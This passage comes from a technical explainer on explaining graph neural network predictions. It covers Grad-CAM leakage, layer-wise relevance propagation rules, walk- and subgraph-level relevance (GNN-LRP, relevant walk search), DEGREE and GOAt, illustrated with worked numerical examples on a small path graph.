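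The contrastivity of nearly 100% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it would occur even if most of the atoms hardly mattered. In a two-class softmax classifier, each training step moves the two classes' weight vectors by equal amounts in opposite directions. An atom with a positive CAM value for one class therefore tends to have a negative value for the other, which the method sets to zero. Almost every atom then appears in exactly one map, which produces both the high contrastivity and the low sparsity.

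The gradient's high fidelity has a similar explanation. Its two maps were nearly identical and covered almost every atom, so the fidelity test blanked almost the whole molecule. Comparing methods at equal sparsity would be fairer, but *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that removing half of a large neighbourhood may not affect a prediction, while removing half of a small one may change it completely. Like other forms of removal, blanking may also give the network inputs unlike its training data, as *WOMBAT* notes.

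Pope and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to look for functional groups, the parts of a molecule that give it a chemical property. They scored each connected group of highlighted atoms by dividing the number of times it was highlighted by the number of times it occurred in the dataset. Amides, sulfonamides, trichloromethyl groups and aromatic structures were among the top results. Laboratory experiments would still be needed to test whether these groups cause the properties. A companion paper, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), warns that the score is sensitive to rare groups, since a group that occurs once and is highlighted gets the maximum value of 1. Where a group ends is also somewhat uncertain, because each final vector mixes information from atoms up to three bonds away.

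### What later work found

*Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) still uses fidelity and sparsity, multiplying them into a single measure, and includes Grad-CAM among its baselines. Grad-CAM has not always done well on such tests. In *Exploring Explainability Methods for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which used the MNIST images of handwritten digits, guided backpropagation had higher fidelity than Grad-CAM and two other methods.

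*Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) reports that CAM-type methods worked poorly on the CrippenLogP task. The target in this task is a sum of known atom values, so the correct attributions are known. Mixing is one possible cause, since a network can predict the right sum while storing part of an atom's value in its neighbours' vectors.

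Ji (2026), in *MolLedger*, tested more directly whether attributions stay with the right atoms. Ji compared pairs of molecules that share a core and differ in one fragment, and defined leakage as the core's share of the change in attributions:

leakage = |change in core| / (|change in core| + |change in fragment|)

The atom that joins the two parts counts as part of the fragment. In the path graph, if C is the fragment and B is the joining atom, then only A belongs to the core. With two layers and a sum readout, raising C's feature from 2 to 3 changes the CAM values from 4, 6 and 5 to 5, 8 and 7. A's value accounts for 1 of the total increase of 5, although only C changed, so the leakage is 0.2. With gradient times input, the leakage is 0.

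Ji measured leakage on 11 properties that matter in drug development, such as solubility. The network had four message-passing layers and a small nonlinear network after the pooling. Grad-CAM had the highest leakage on all 11 tasks, from 0.42 to 0.69, while integrated gradients ranged from 0.16 to 0.46. Grad-CAM's attributions also added up less accurately to the prediction than those of integrated gradients, but the change it assigned to the swapped fragment was closer to the measured change in the property on every task. Some leakage may be correct, since a new fragment can alter how the core affects the property.

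In Ji's formula for Grad-CAM, leakage has two causes. Messages from the new fragment change a core atom's final vector, and the averaged gradients change because the layers after the pooling respond to the whole molecule. A linear classifier with sum pooling removes the second cause, since its weights are the same for every molecule.

Ji also trained a network close to this design, which computes each atom's score as a linear function of its final vector. These scores are CAM values, and their leakage was only 0.06 to 0.28. This suggests that changing gradients caused much of Grad-CAM's leakage, but Ji had also trained this network to match its atom scores to known chemical properties of the atoms, which probably reduced leakage as well.

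The simpler design made some predictions much less accurate than those of the network with nonlinear layers after the pooling. The average error rose from 69.2 to 146.5 for kinetic solubility, but only from 0.40 to 0.41 for logD, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water.

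## Relevance propagation: dividing the score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first divides the score among the values of the last layer, as CAM does, but then continues back to the input features. In the one-layer path graph, CAM assigned 3 of the total score of 6 to node B and stopped there. LRP passes this 3 on to the nodes whose features produced it.

### The general step

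A neuron's relevance is the share of the score assigned to it during the backward pass. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers and defined it by two conditions. The shares that a neuron passes to its inputs must add up to its own relevance, and its relevance must be the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. Together these conditions guarantee that the relevance in every layer adds up to the score, a property called conservation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out.

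The two conditions leave open how a neuron divides its relevance. Let neuron k have inputs aⱼ with weights wⱼₖ, so that input j contributes aⱼwⱼₖ, and let zₖ be the sum of these contributions. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance in proportion to them:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

The activation function does not appear in this formula. It matters only because it determines the neuron's output, which in turn determines how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above.

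A division can conserve relevance without being sensible. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the contributions' absolute values. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and contributions of 5, 1 and −4, the shares are 1, 0.2 and 0.8. They add up to 2, but the input that lowered the neuron's value looks like support for the prediction.

### LRP-0 on the path graph

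In the two-layer path graph, B's score of 6 is the sum of the first-layer values 1, 3 and 2, so B passes 1 to A's first-layer neuron, 3 to its own and 2 to C's.

Each of these neurons now divides its relevance among the input features. A's value of 1 came entirely from A's feature, with 0 from B's, so A's feature gets 1. B's value of 3 was 1 from A's feature, 0 from B's and 2 from C's, so A's feature gets another 1 and C's gets 2. C's value of 2 came from C's feature, which gets 2 more.

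| Layer | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer (the score) | | 6 | | 6 |
| First layer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Input features | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The result is the same as gradient times input. The shares that cross each edge also match the layerwise edge gradients.

### Rules for negative and cancelling contributions

All the contributions in the path graph are positive or zero. Trained networks also have negative contributions, and the propagation rules differ mainly in how they handle them. The table shows five rules applied to the neuron with contributions 5, 1 and −4 and relevance 2. The superscripts + and − mark the positive and negative parts of a number, and the inputs aⱼ are not negative.

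| Rule | Fraction of Rₖ passed to input j | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ | 5, 1, −4 | 2 |
| LRP-epsilon (ε = 0.5) | aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε sign(zₖ)) | 4, 0.8, −3.2 | 1.6 |
| LRP-gamma (γ = 1) | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) | 2.5, 0.5, −1 | 2 |
| z-plus | aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ | 1.67, 0.33, 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | α aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − β aⱼwⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁻ | 3.33, 0.67, −2 | 2 |

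**LRP-0** keeps every contribution at its full size, so the shares can be much larger than the relevance. If the third contribution were −5.9, the sum zₖ would be only 0.1, and LRP-0 would turn a relevance of 2 into shares of 100, 20 and −118.

Bach and colleagues addressed this with **LRP-epsilon**, which adds a constant ε to keep the denominator away from zero, but relevance is then no longer conserved. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with a sum of 20 passes on 98% of its relevance, one with a sum of 2 passes on 80%, and one with a sum of 0.1 passes on only 17%. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), the constant absorbs relevance where the contributions are weak or contradictory.

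**LRP-gamma** enlarges the positive weights before dividing the score. The negative input still gets a negative share, but a smaller one. With γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches **z-plus**, which ignores negative contributions. Both rules conserve the score if there are no biases. In the case with −5.9, z-plus would still give 1.67, 0.33 and 0.

The **alpha-beta** rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. It conserves relevance if α − β = 1 and the neuron has contributions of both signs. If all contributions are positive, no input receives the negative part, so with α = 2 the neuron passes on twice its relevance. In the path graph this happens in both layers, so the attributions become 8, 0 and 16, or 24 in total. Baldassarre and Azizpour found the rule unstable when β was nonzero and many inputs or weights were zero, which is common in graphs with categorical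 features.

The sign convention for β also varies. Bach and colleagues add the second term instead of subtracting it and require α + β = 1. One of their examples sets both to 1/2, which would give the input that contributes −4 a relevance of +1. Anyone copying parameter values from a paper therefore needs to check the sign in its formula.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* justifies z-plus theoretically through deep Taylor decomposition, which compares the neuron's present state with a nearby one in which its output has just reached zero. To find that state, the method keeps the inputs with negative weights fixed and shrinks the others by a common factor. In the example, the positive contributions must fall from 6 to 4, so the first falls by 1.67 and the second by 0.33, which are the z-plus shares. The argument requires zero or negative biases and assumes that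 the ratio of a neuron's relevance to its output is constant near the input, which is only approximately true.

Dropping negative contributions can give relevance to a feature that has no effect. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are never negative. The result is always x₁, so x₂ has no effect. With both features at 1, the score is 1, and LRP-0 correctly gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Under z-plus, the second neuron gets no relevance because its weight is negative, and the first divides the whole score equally between the features, so x₂ receives 0.5. LRP-gamma with γ = 1 gives it 0.33. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that some rules give relevance to an input that plays no part in the function.

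Users can choose a different rule for each layer. Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, lists LRP-gamma among the rules for lower layers, with a default γ of 0.25. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, combinations of rules have matched model behaviour better than any single rule. A drawback, according to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), is that users must then adjust the parameters or the mixture for each dataset. For graphs, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules on one fixed model.

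### Where the biases put relevance

If the sum zₖ includes a bias bₖ, the inputs together receive

Rₖ (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

A positive bias absorbs relevance, while a negative bias gives the inputs extra relevance. In the earlier example of ReLU(x − 10), LRP-0 assigns x more than the whole score, as gradient times input does.

A second option is to leave the bias out of the denominator, which divides its share among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Bach and colleagues mention a third option, redistributing that share over the inputs, for instance equally. The path graph with a bias of 1 in the first layer shows the difference. Its first-layer values are 2, 4 and 3, and its score is 9.

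| Treatment of the bias | A | B | C | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| The denominator omits the bias | 3.33 | 0 | 5.67 | 0 | 9 |
| The inputs divide its share equally | 2.83 | 1.33 | 4.83 | 0 | 9 |

Only the first row agrees with gradient times input. The other two distribute the whole score among the nodes, including the part that did not come from the nodes' features. In the last row, B receives 1.33 although its feature is 0.

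Implementations treat the bias differently. The z-plus code in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* sets it to zero before the backward pass, while the gamma rule of Julia-XAI keeps it in the denominator and enlarges it if it is positive. Two packages can therefore give different attributions under what looks like the same rule. The same paper recommends forcing biases to be zero or negative during training to avoid much of the problem.

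### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives every neuron the relevance

Rₖ = aₖ × ∂S/∂aₖ

This holds at the score itself, where the relevance is S and the derivative is 1. If it holds in one layer, then in the layer below

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ/zₖ) aₖ ∂S/∂aₖ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ (aₖ/zₖ) ∂S/∂aₖ

The ratio aₖ/zₖ of a ReLU's output to its input is 1 if the input is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is the ReLU's derivative. The sum on the right is then the chain rule for ∂S/∂aⱼ, so Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ. At the input layer this is gradient times input. The proof holds with biases as long as zₖ includes them. It also applies to GNNs with fixed edge weights, since these only multiply the weights wⱼₖ.

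The result makes small denominators less of a problem. If LRP-0 runs through the whole network, a neuron with an output of 0.1 has a relevance of 0.1 times its gradient. With a gradient of 1, the contributions 5, 1 and −5.9 receive shares of 5, 1 and −5.9, rather than the 100, 20 and −118 above. Large positive and negative shares still cancel, but they do not grow without limit as the sum approaches zero.

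Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for any activation function f, LRP with a negligible epsilon equals the input times a modified gradient in which f(z)/z replaces the derivative of f. For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. For a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 at zero, the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01, although the slope there is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the method failed on sigmoid and softplus networks, with a few features receiving most of the attribution. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) later derived the equality for ReLU networks by comparing how the two methods divide the terms of a Taylor expansion.

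LRP-0 therefore has the same weakness under saturation as gradient times input. In the earlier infection network, S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), two sick neighbours bring the ReLU's output to 0, so the output's bias receives the whole score of 1. The other rules in the table don't help, because they too give no relevance to a neuron whose output is 0.

The other rules do differ from the gradient elsewhere. Under LRP-gamma, a neuron's relevance is still its output times a factor that the backward pass computes, but this factor is no longer the derivative. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* interprets the factor's formula as a smooth variant of the chain rule, and the smoothing affects how stable the attributions are.

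### What changes on a graph

In the layer H' = ReLU(A H W), each neuron has inputs from several nodes. Let λᵤᵥ be the entry of the adjacency matrix for the edge from node u to node v. Entry j of u's vector then contributes λᵤᵥ hᵤⱼ wⱼₖ to neuron k at node v, and the denominator of the rule sums these contributions over all neighbours u and entries j.

The contribution is a product of an edge, a feature and a weight, but LRP assigns all of it to the feature. LRP treats the adjacency matrix as a fixed part of the model, so the matrix, like the weights, affects how the score is divided but receives no relevance. The problem is most obvious in graphs without node features, where users often set every feature to 1. In the path graph, the score is then 7 and the relevances are 2, 3 and 2. These relevances depend entirely on the edges, but LRP assigns them to features that carry no information.

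Baldassarre and Azizpour propose recording the relevance that passes between nodes at each step of message passing to identify the important connections, even when the edges have no features. GNN-LRP goes further by keeping a separate share of the relevance for every walk.

The backward pass needs little extra code. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* breaks the z-plus rule into four operations, which for a graph layer become:

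1. Compute Z = A H W⁺, the sum of positive contributions at every neuron.
2. Divide the relevance of each neuron by its entry in Z.
3. Multiply the result by the transposes of A and W⁺, which sends it back along the edges.
4. Multiply each entry by the corresponding entry of H.

In the first layer of the path graph, both the relevances and Z are 1, 3 and 2, so the second operation gives 1, 1 and 1. The third gives 2, 3 and 2, and multiplying by the features 1, 0 and 2 gives 2, 0 and 4. For more complicated networks, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that frameworks such as PyTorch already record for computing gradients.

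**Normalised aggregation.** If a layer averages over neighbours, every contribution to a node has the same divisor, which cancels in the rule. The GCN's normalisation also divides by the square root of the sending node's degree, which does not cancel. If two neighbours have identical vectors but degrees of 2 and 8, their contributions are in the ratio 2 to 1, so with no other inputs they receive two thirds and one third of the relevance. LRP also treats the degrees as fixed. Deleting an edge would change the degrees and therefore the weights of other messages, so a node's relevance may not predict the effect of removing that node.

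**Maximum aggregation.** Bach and colleagues' rule for a maximum gives all the relevance to the largest input. If a node has two equally sick neighbours, only one gets the relevance. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends dividing relevance in proportion to the inputs' values instead, but on a graph this may spread it too widely. If two neighbours send messages of 1 and twenty others send 0.1, half the relevance goes to the twenty, although none of them affected the maximum. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest searching for the inputs that would lead to a similar prediction if chosen as the maximum, and dividing the relevance only among those.

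An attention layer computes the edge weights from the node vectors. Each message is then a product of two quantities that both depend on the features, but the basic rule only covers dividing a sum. The simplest choice is to fix the attention weights at their computed values, like the entries of the adjacency matrix. Conservation then holds, but LRP-0 no longer equals gradient times input.

Suppose a node has two neighbours with features 1 and 2, and softmax turns these numbers into attention weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The weighted sum is 1.73. With the attention weights held fixed, LRP-0 assigns 0.27 to the first neighbour and 1.46 to the second. Gradient times input also counts how each feature changes the attention weights, and gives 0.07 and 1.86, which add up to 1.93. Holding the weights fixed makes the relevances add up to the weighted sum, but a feature that only determines which neighbour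 gets attention receives no relevance.

### Excitation backpropagation

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) derives nearly the same method as z-plus from a probabilistic model of attention. Its backward pass starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class. Each neuron then passes its probability to its inputs in proportion to aⱼwⱼₖ, using positive weights only. This is the z-plus formula, as *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* points out, but the total is 1 instead of the score, so the size of the score is lost. For the path graph it gives 1/3, 0 and 2/3, the same shares as z-plus.

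Because the method follows only positive weights, a node that supports two classes equally can appear in the maps of both. The contrastive version runs a second signal for the opposite of the class and subtracts it. According to *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017), this cancels the neurons common to both signals and brings out those specific to the class. Pope and colleagues applied both versions to graphs.

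### The first tests of LRP on graphs

Baldassarre and Azizpour adapted LRP to a general type of GNN in which nodes, edges and the whole graph can have features. For their infection task, they trained on 100,000 random graphs of up to 30 people and tested on graphs of up to 60. Each person and link also had uninformative features, which a good attribution should ignore. They coded the features as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 because LRP gives a feature of 0 no relevance. With this coding, the feature for being healthy can receive negative relevance for the prediction that a person will fall ill.

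The choice of aggregation affected both the predictions and their explanations. When a healthy person had two sick neighbours, all three methods tested found only one of them in the network with maximum aggregation, but found both in the network that summed the messages. However, the summing network, unlike the other one, gave the wrong prediction for an immune person surrounded by sick neighbours, where many small contributions can add up to a large one.

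For the second task, they trained networks with three to five layers to predict how well about 1,000 organic compounds dissolve in water. LRP gave positive relevance to hydroxyl groups, which make molecules more soluble, and negative relevance to non-polar aromatic rings. In 4-hexylresorcinol, the long hydrocarbon chain received negative relevance. These attributions agree with textbook chemistry. Baldassarre and Azizpour also altered one molecule by hand, turning single carbon–oxygen bonds into double ones and then removing oxygen atoms, in the order that LRP suggested. The predicted solubility fell as intended. However, these are selected examples, and the study did not measure how often the attributions were right.

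The study may also not describe its rule accurately. The formula it calls epsilon-stabilised uses only positive contributions, which makes it a form of z-plus with a bias. Under this formula, a positive prediction could never lead to negative relevance, but it does in several of the examples, so the experiments probably used a signed rule.

Solubility shows why the treatment of biases matters for regression. The network predicted 0.74 for glucose, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means one mole per litre. Switching to millimoles would add 3 to every prediction, and adding 3 to the output's bias would achieve this. If the bias keeps its share of the relevance, the atoms' relevances stay the same. If the denominator omits the bias, every atom's relevance becomes five times as large because the score is now 3.74, although the molecule has not changed. Baldassarre and Azizpour let the biases keep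 their share and accepted that the atoms' relevances would not add up to the prediction.

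## Attributing a prediction to walks and subgraphs

In the path graph, LRP gives A's feature a relevance of 2. Half of it comes back through A's first-layer neuron and half through B's, but the backward pass adds the two at the input. GNN-LRP, the method of Schnake and colleagues, skips this addition and gives each walk its own relevance.

### What node scores leave out

A node's score does not show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections. Schnake and colleagues give an example from a GCN that classifies film reviews, where the nodes are words and the edges are grammatical links. In one sentence, "like" came after "didn't" but still contributed positively in a model that only counts words. It did not contribute positively in the GCN, which combines each word with its grammatical neighbours.

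The path graph has seven walks that end at B in the second layer:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A→A→B | 1 |
| A→B→B | 1 |
| B→A→B | 0 |
| B→B→B | 0 |
| B→C→B | 0 |
| C→B→B | 2 |
| C→C→B | 2 |
| Total | 6 |

Summing the walk relevances by first node gives 2, 0 and 4, the LRP relevances of the input features. Summing them by middle node gives 1, 3 and 2, the relevances in the first layer, which show B's role as a relay. The walk relevances determine both sets of node scores but can't be recovered from either set.

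### The nested rule

For a graph convolution, GNN-LRP uses the LRP-gamma rule with enlarged weights ŵⱼₖ = wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺. If a walk goes from node u to node v and then onwards, the relevance of entry j of u's vector is

R(uⱼ, v, …) = Σₖ (λᵤᵥ hᵤⱼ ŵⱼₖ / pᵥₖ) R(vₖ, …)

where pᵥₖ is the sum of λᵤᵥ hᵤⱼ ŵⱼₖ over all nodes u and entries j. The sum in the rule covers only the neurons k of the single node v. Ordinary LRP would also sum over every other node that receives a message from u.

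The rule starts at the output and extends each walk by one node at every step. In the path graph, the first step splits the score of 6 into 1 for A→B, 3 for B→B and 2 for C→B. The second step splits the 3 for B→B into 1 for A→B→B, 0 for B→B→B and 2 for C→B→B.

Ordinary gradient software can do this calculation. Schnake and colleagues rewrite each neuron's output as pᵥₖ times the ratio of the output to pᵥₖ, and treat the ratio as a constant. The output stays the same, but its gradient now follows the LRP rule. In each layer, a mask blocks the gradient at every node except the one on the walk, so each walk needs its own pass.

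### The link to a Taylor expansion

Walks also appear when one treats the edges as the network's input. Let AB stand for the weight of the edge from A to B, and likewise for the other edges. Leaving out the walks that start at B, whose feature is 0, the path graph's score is

S = AA·AB + AB·BB + 2 CB·BB + 2 CC·CB

Each term is one walk. The first derivative with respect to an edge combines all the terms that contain that edge. The second derivative with respect to CC and CB isolates the term that contains both edges and gives 2.

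Schnake and colleagues prove a general version for networks with T layers, ReLUs and no biases. Near a given graph, the score is a polynomial in the edge weights, and every term has exactly T of them. They expand it around a graph whose edge weights are all s times the real ones, and let s go to zero. Terms of lower order vanish because they still contain a factor of s, and derivatives of order higher than T are zero. Only the terms of order T remain:

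relevance of T edges = (1/α!) × (∂ᵀS / ∂λ₁…∂λ_T) × λ₁ × … × λ_T

The divisor α! corrects for repeated edges. If the same edge occurs twice, as in B→B→B, it is 2.

Several walks can share one of these terms. For example, in a three-layer network, B→B→A→B and B→A→B→B use the same three edges in a different order. The walk scores split the term between the two walks, which shows in which layer a message crossed each edge.

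With γ = 0, GNN-LRP computes exactly these terms, divided among the walks. If γ is larger, the scores no longer correspond to an expansion of the whole network, and their only justification is deep Taylor decomposition, applied to one neuron at a time.

Schnake and colleagues nevertheless recommend a larger γ because the results are less noisy. In one test, they added nodes to an empty graph in the order given by each method and averaged the network's output as the graph grew, with higher averages being better. The table includes a graph isomorphism network (GIN), whose layers each contain a small neural network, and an image classifier that they treat as a GNN on a grid.

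| Network | Nodes, γ = 0 | Nodes, LRP-gamma | Walks, γ = 0 | Walks, LRP-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, synthetic graphs | 2.00 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 |
| GIN, synthetic graphs | 2.96 | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 |
| Spectral network, synthetic graphs | −0.87 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.29 |
| GCN, film reviews | 19.34 | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 |
| VGG-16, images | 9.46 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 |

Walks with LRP-gamma did best among these four in every row, although GNNExplainer scored slightly higher on the reviews, at 20.23. But node scores with LRP-gamma beat walks with γ = 0 in four of the five rows, so much of the improvement came from the propagation rule rather than the walks. In a second test, which removed nodes while trying to keep the output unchanged, walks with LRP-gamma again did best, but the order of the other two varied.

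### Adding up the walks inside a subgraph

A list of thousands of walks is hard to read, so Schnake and colleagues also define the relevance of a subgraph as the sum over all walks that stay inside it. In the path graph, this gives 2 for the subgraph of A and B, and 4 for B and C. The network would produce the same scores if the remaining node were absent, because removing it does not switch any ReLU on or off. In a trained network, removing a node might switch a ReLU, and the subgraph's relevance would then differ from the network's score without that node.

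The sum can also reveal joint effects. If the two-layer path network had a sum readout, its score would be 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. The relevance would be 4 for the subgraph of A and B, and 8 for the subgraph of B and C. The remaining 3 comes from A→B→C and C→B→A, the only walks that visit all three nodes. Xiong and colleagues found such an effect in a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. A nitro group and the carbon ring next to it together had a high relevance, which scores for single atoms could not show.

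The difficulty is the number of walks. A subgraph of s nodes can contain about s^L walks in a network with L layers. In their 2022 paper, Xiong and colleagues avoid listing them. A walk's relevance is a product of factors that each depend only on two consecutive neurons, like the probability of a path in a Markov chain. The sum over all walks can therefore be taken one layer at a time:

1. Start with the relevances in the last layer and discard those of nodes outside the subgraph.
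2. Propagate the rest back one layer with the usual LRP rule.
3. Discard whatever has reached nodes outside the subgraph, and repeat until the input.

For the subgraph of A and B, the score of 6 at B splits in the first layer into 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, and the method discards C's 2. A's neuron passes its 1 to A's feature. B's neuron passes 1 to A's feature and 2 to C's, and the method discards that 2 as well. The remaining relevance is 2, as before.

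This reduces the computation from about s^L to about L × s², so it grows linearly with depth. For subgraphs of five nodes in a seven-layer GIN, the time fell from 142 to about 0.01 seconds. On a graph of words with a three-layer GCN, it fell from 316 to 0.03 seconds.

### Walks that leave the subgraph

The original definition ignores any walk that steps outside the subgraph even once. Xiong and colleagues argue that an important subgraph should meet two conditions: the network makes nearly the same prediction from the subgraph alone, and a very different one without it. The original sum addresses only the first condition. They therefore add a factor α between 0 and 1:

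relevance of the subgraph = Σ αᵐ × (relevance of the walk)

The sum covers every walk that visits the subgraph at least once, and m is the number of positions where the walk is outside the subgraph. Setting α = 0 gives the original definition.

If the subgraph is node C alone, the walk C→C→B is outside it at one position and C→B→B at two, so C's relevance is 2α + 2α². This is 0 for α = 0, 1.5 for α = 1/2 and 4 for α = 1. The value at α = 1 equals the drop in the score when C is removed. More generally, if relevance is conserved, α = 1 gives the score minus the relevance of the rest of the graph. Two backward passes are enough to compute the relevance for any α.

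The best value of α depends on the task. In synthetic graphs of 25 nodes, five of which form a planted pattern, the method found the pattern most reliably with α near 0, unsurprisingly, since the other nodes are random. On real molecules and sentences, it sometimes predicted the effect of adding or removing nodes better with a positive α. With the best α, the method beat GNNExplainer, gradients and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons. But Xiong and colleagues chose this α after seeing the results, and they leave the problem of choosing it in advance to future work.

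### Searching for the most relevant walks

Computing a subgraph's relevance requires choosing the subgraph first. Domain knowledge may suggest one, but a user studying an epidemic may want to discover the route of infection. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, therefore search for the most relevant walks directly.

The max-product algorithm, which finds the most probable path in a Markov chain, can be adapted to LRP. Working back from the output, it stores the best continuation for each neuron and drops all others. Dropping them is safe if all factors are positive, because the best continuation then does not depend on how the walk reached that neuron. LRP introduces two complications.

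One complication is that shares can be negative. The product of two negative shares is positive, so the continuation that looks worst may belong to the best walk. The algorithm therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance and then keeps the positive ones. Another complication is that a walk between nodes combines many routes through individual neurons, and different neurons of one node may have different best continuations. The search is exact for routes through single neurons but approximate for walks between nodes, where it works well if the neurons of a node divide their relevance in similar proportions.

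To find more walks, the algorithm groups the remaining ones by the layer in which they first differ from the best walk, and searches each group. If the best walk in the path graph is C→B→B, the first group contains walks that start at A or B, the second contains walks that start at C but do not go to B next, and the third contains walks that start with C→B but do not end at B. The second group includes C→C→B, whose relevance is also 2.

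Xiong and colleagues compared the approximation with a full list of walks on ten graphs from each of four datasets. The approximation was generally accurate for γ of at least 0.2 but poor for LRP-0, the only rule whose walk scores are exact Taylor terms. The paper gives no theoretical guarantee of accuracy for the other rules.

The largest test simulated infections among 1,000 people over four steps. Two percent were carriers at the start, and each carrier infected each neighbour with a probability of 0.6. A four-layer GCN predicted who would be infected with an accuracy of 82.5%, close to the 83.1% of a predictor that used the true data-generating process. The top five walks recovered the true chain of infection with 94% recall. Two methods that assembled chains from the integrated gradients of single edges did clearly worse. Finding the top 25 walks took 1.2 seconds, while scoring every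 walk would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years, by the paper's estimate.

### DEGREE: following a group of nodes forwards

All of these methods pass relevance back from the output, whereas *DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts at the input. The user chooses a group of nodes as the target, and the method splits every vector in the network into a target part t and a background part b. At the input, t contains the features of the chosen nodes and b contains those of all other nodes.

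A graph convolution without a bias is linear, so it processes the two parts separately. If there is a bias, they share it in proportion to their absolute sizes. At a ReLU, the target part comes first:

new t = ReLU(t)

new b = ReLU(t + b) − ReLU(t)

The two parts always add up to the neuron's real output. But the scores of separate groups need not add up, as the earlier neuron with contributions 5, 1 and −4 and an output of 2 shows:

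| Target | t before the ReLU | New t | New b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 and −4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three targets score 5, 1 and 0, which add up to 6 instead of 2. The input that contributes −4 scores 0 by itself, but adding it to the first input lowers the group's score from 5 to 1. DEGREE can detect interactions this way.

Feng and colleagues present DEGREE as an alternative to changing the input, which can give a network unnatural data. But in a GCN without biases that pools by sum or average, the target part never depends on the background, so DEGREE's score equals the score the network would produce with all other nodes' features set to zero. DEGREE and zeroing differ only where the target and background parts interact, as in biases, max pooling and attention.

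In the path graph, DEGREE assigns node C a score of 4, while the subgraph relevance of C with α = 0 is 0. DEGREE tracks C's feature as it spreads to other nodes, but subgraph relevance counts only walks that stay at C, and none of those reach the output. Neither method gives B alone any credit for relaying messages.

Feng and colleagues choose the groups by starting with single nodes and merging them into larger subgraphs. For each candidate group, they sample surrounding nodes by random walks and measure how much the group adds to their score. They then add the neighbours whose effect on the subgraph differs most from that of the other candidates, until the subgraph covers the whole graph or they reach a step limit. In one molecule, a nitro group counted moderately towards mutagenicity and a carbon ring counted against it, but the two together counted strongly towards it.

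On four synthetic tasks, DEGREE ranked a part of the planted pattern above a part outside it with a probability (AUC) of 0.93 to 0.99 for GCNs. PGExplainer, which trains a second network to predict important edges, reached 0.89 to 0.96. On molecules, DEGREE scored 0.88 and PGExplainer 0.84. The molecule test counts only nitrogen–hydrogen and nitrogen–oxygen bonds as important, so highlighting the carbon ring lowers a method's score, even though DEGREE's own example suggests that the ring matters.

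### GOAt: dividing products equally

*GOAt* (graph output attribution) also works from the forward pass but needs no target group. It writes the output as a sum of products, each consisting of edge weights, a feature, learned weights and activation factors. An activation factor is the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, which for a ReLU is 1 or 0.

Each product is divided equally among its variable factors. If a product of three edges equals 10, each edge gets 10/3, because deleting any one of them would reduce the product to zero. Without activation functions, the path graph's edges would get half their earlier gradients, such as 2 for C→B and 1.5 for B→B. Integrated gradients starting from a graph without edges would give the same values.

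Activation factors also get equal shares, but they are not part of the input, so *GOAt* divides each factor's share equally among the features and edges that can affect its neuron. An edge with a strong message therefore gets as much of this share as one with a weak message. In a GCN with three graph layers and a two-layer classifier, four of the eight variables in the main products are activation factors, so this rule distributes half of the products' value.

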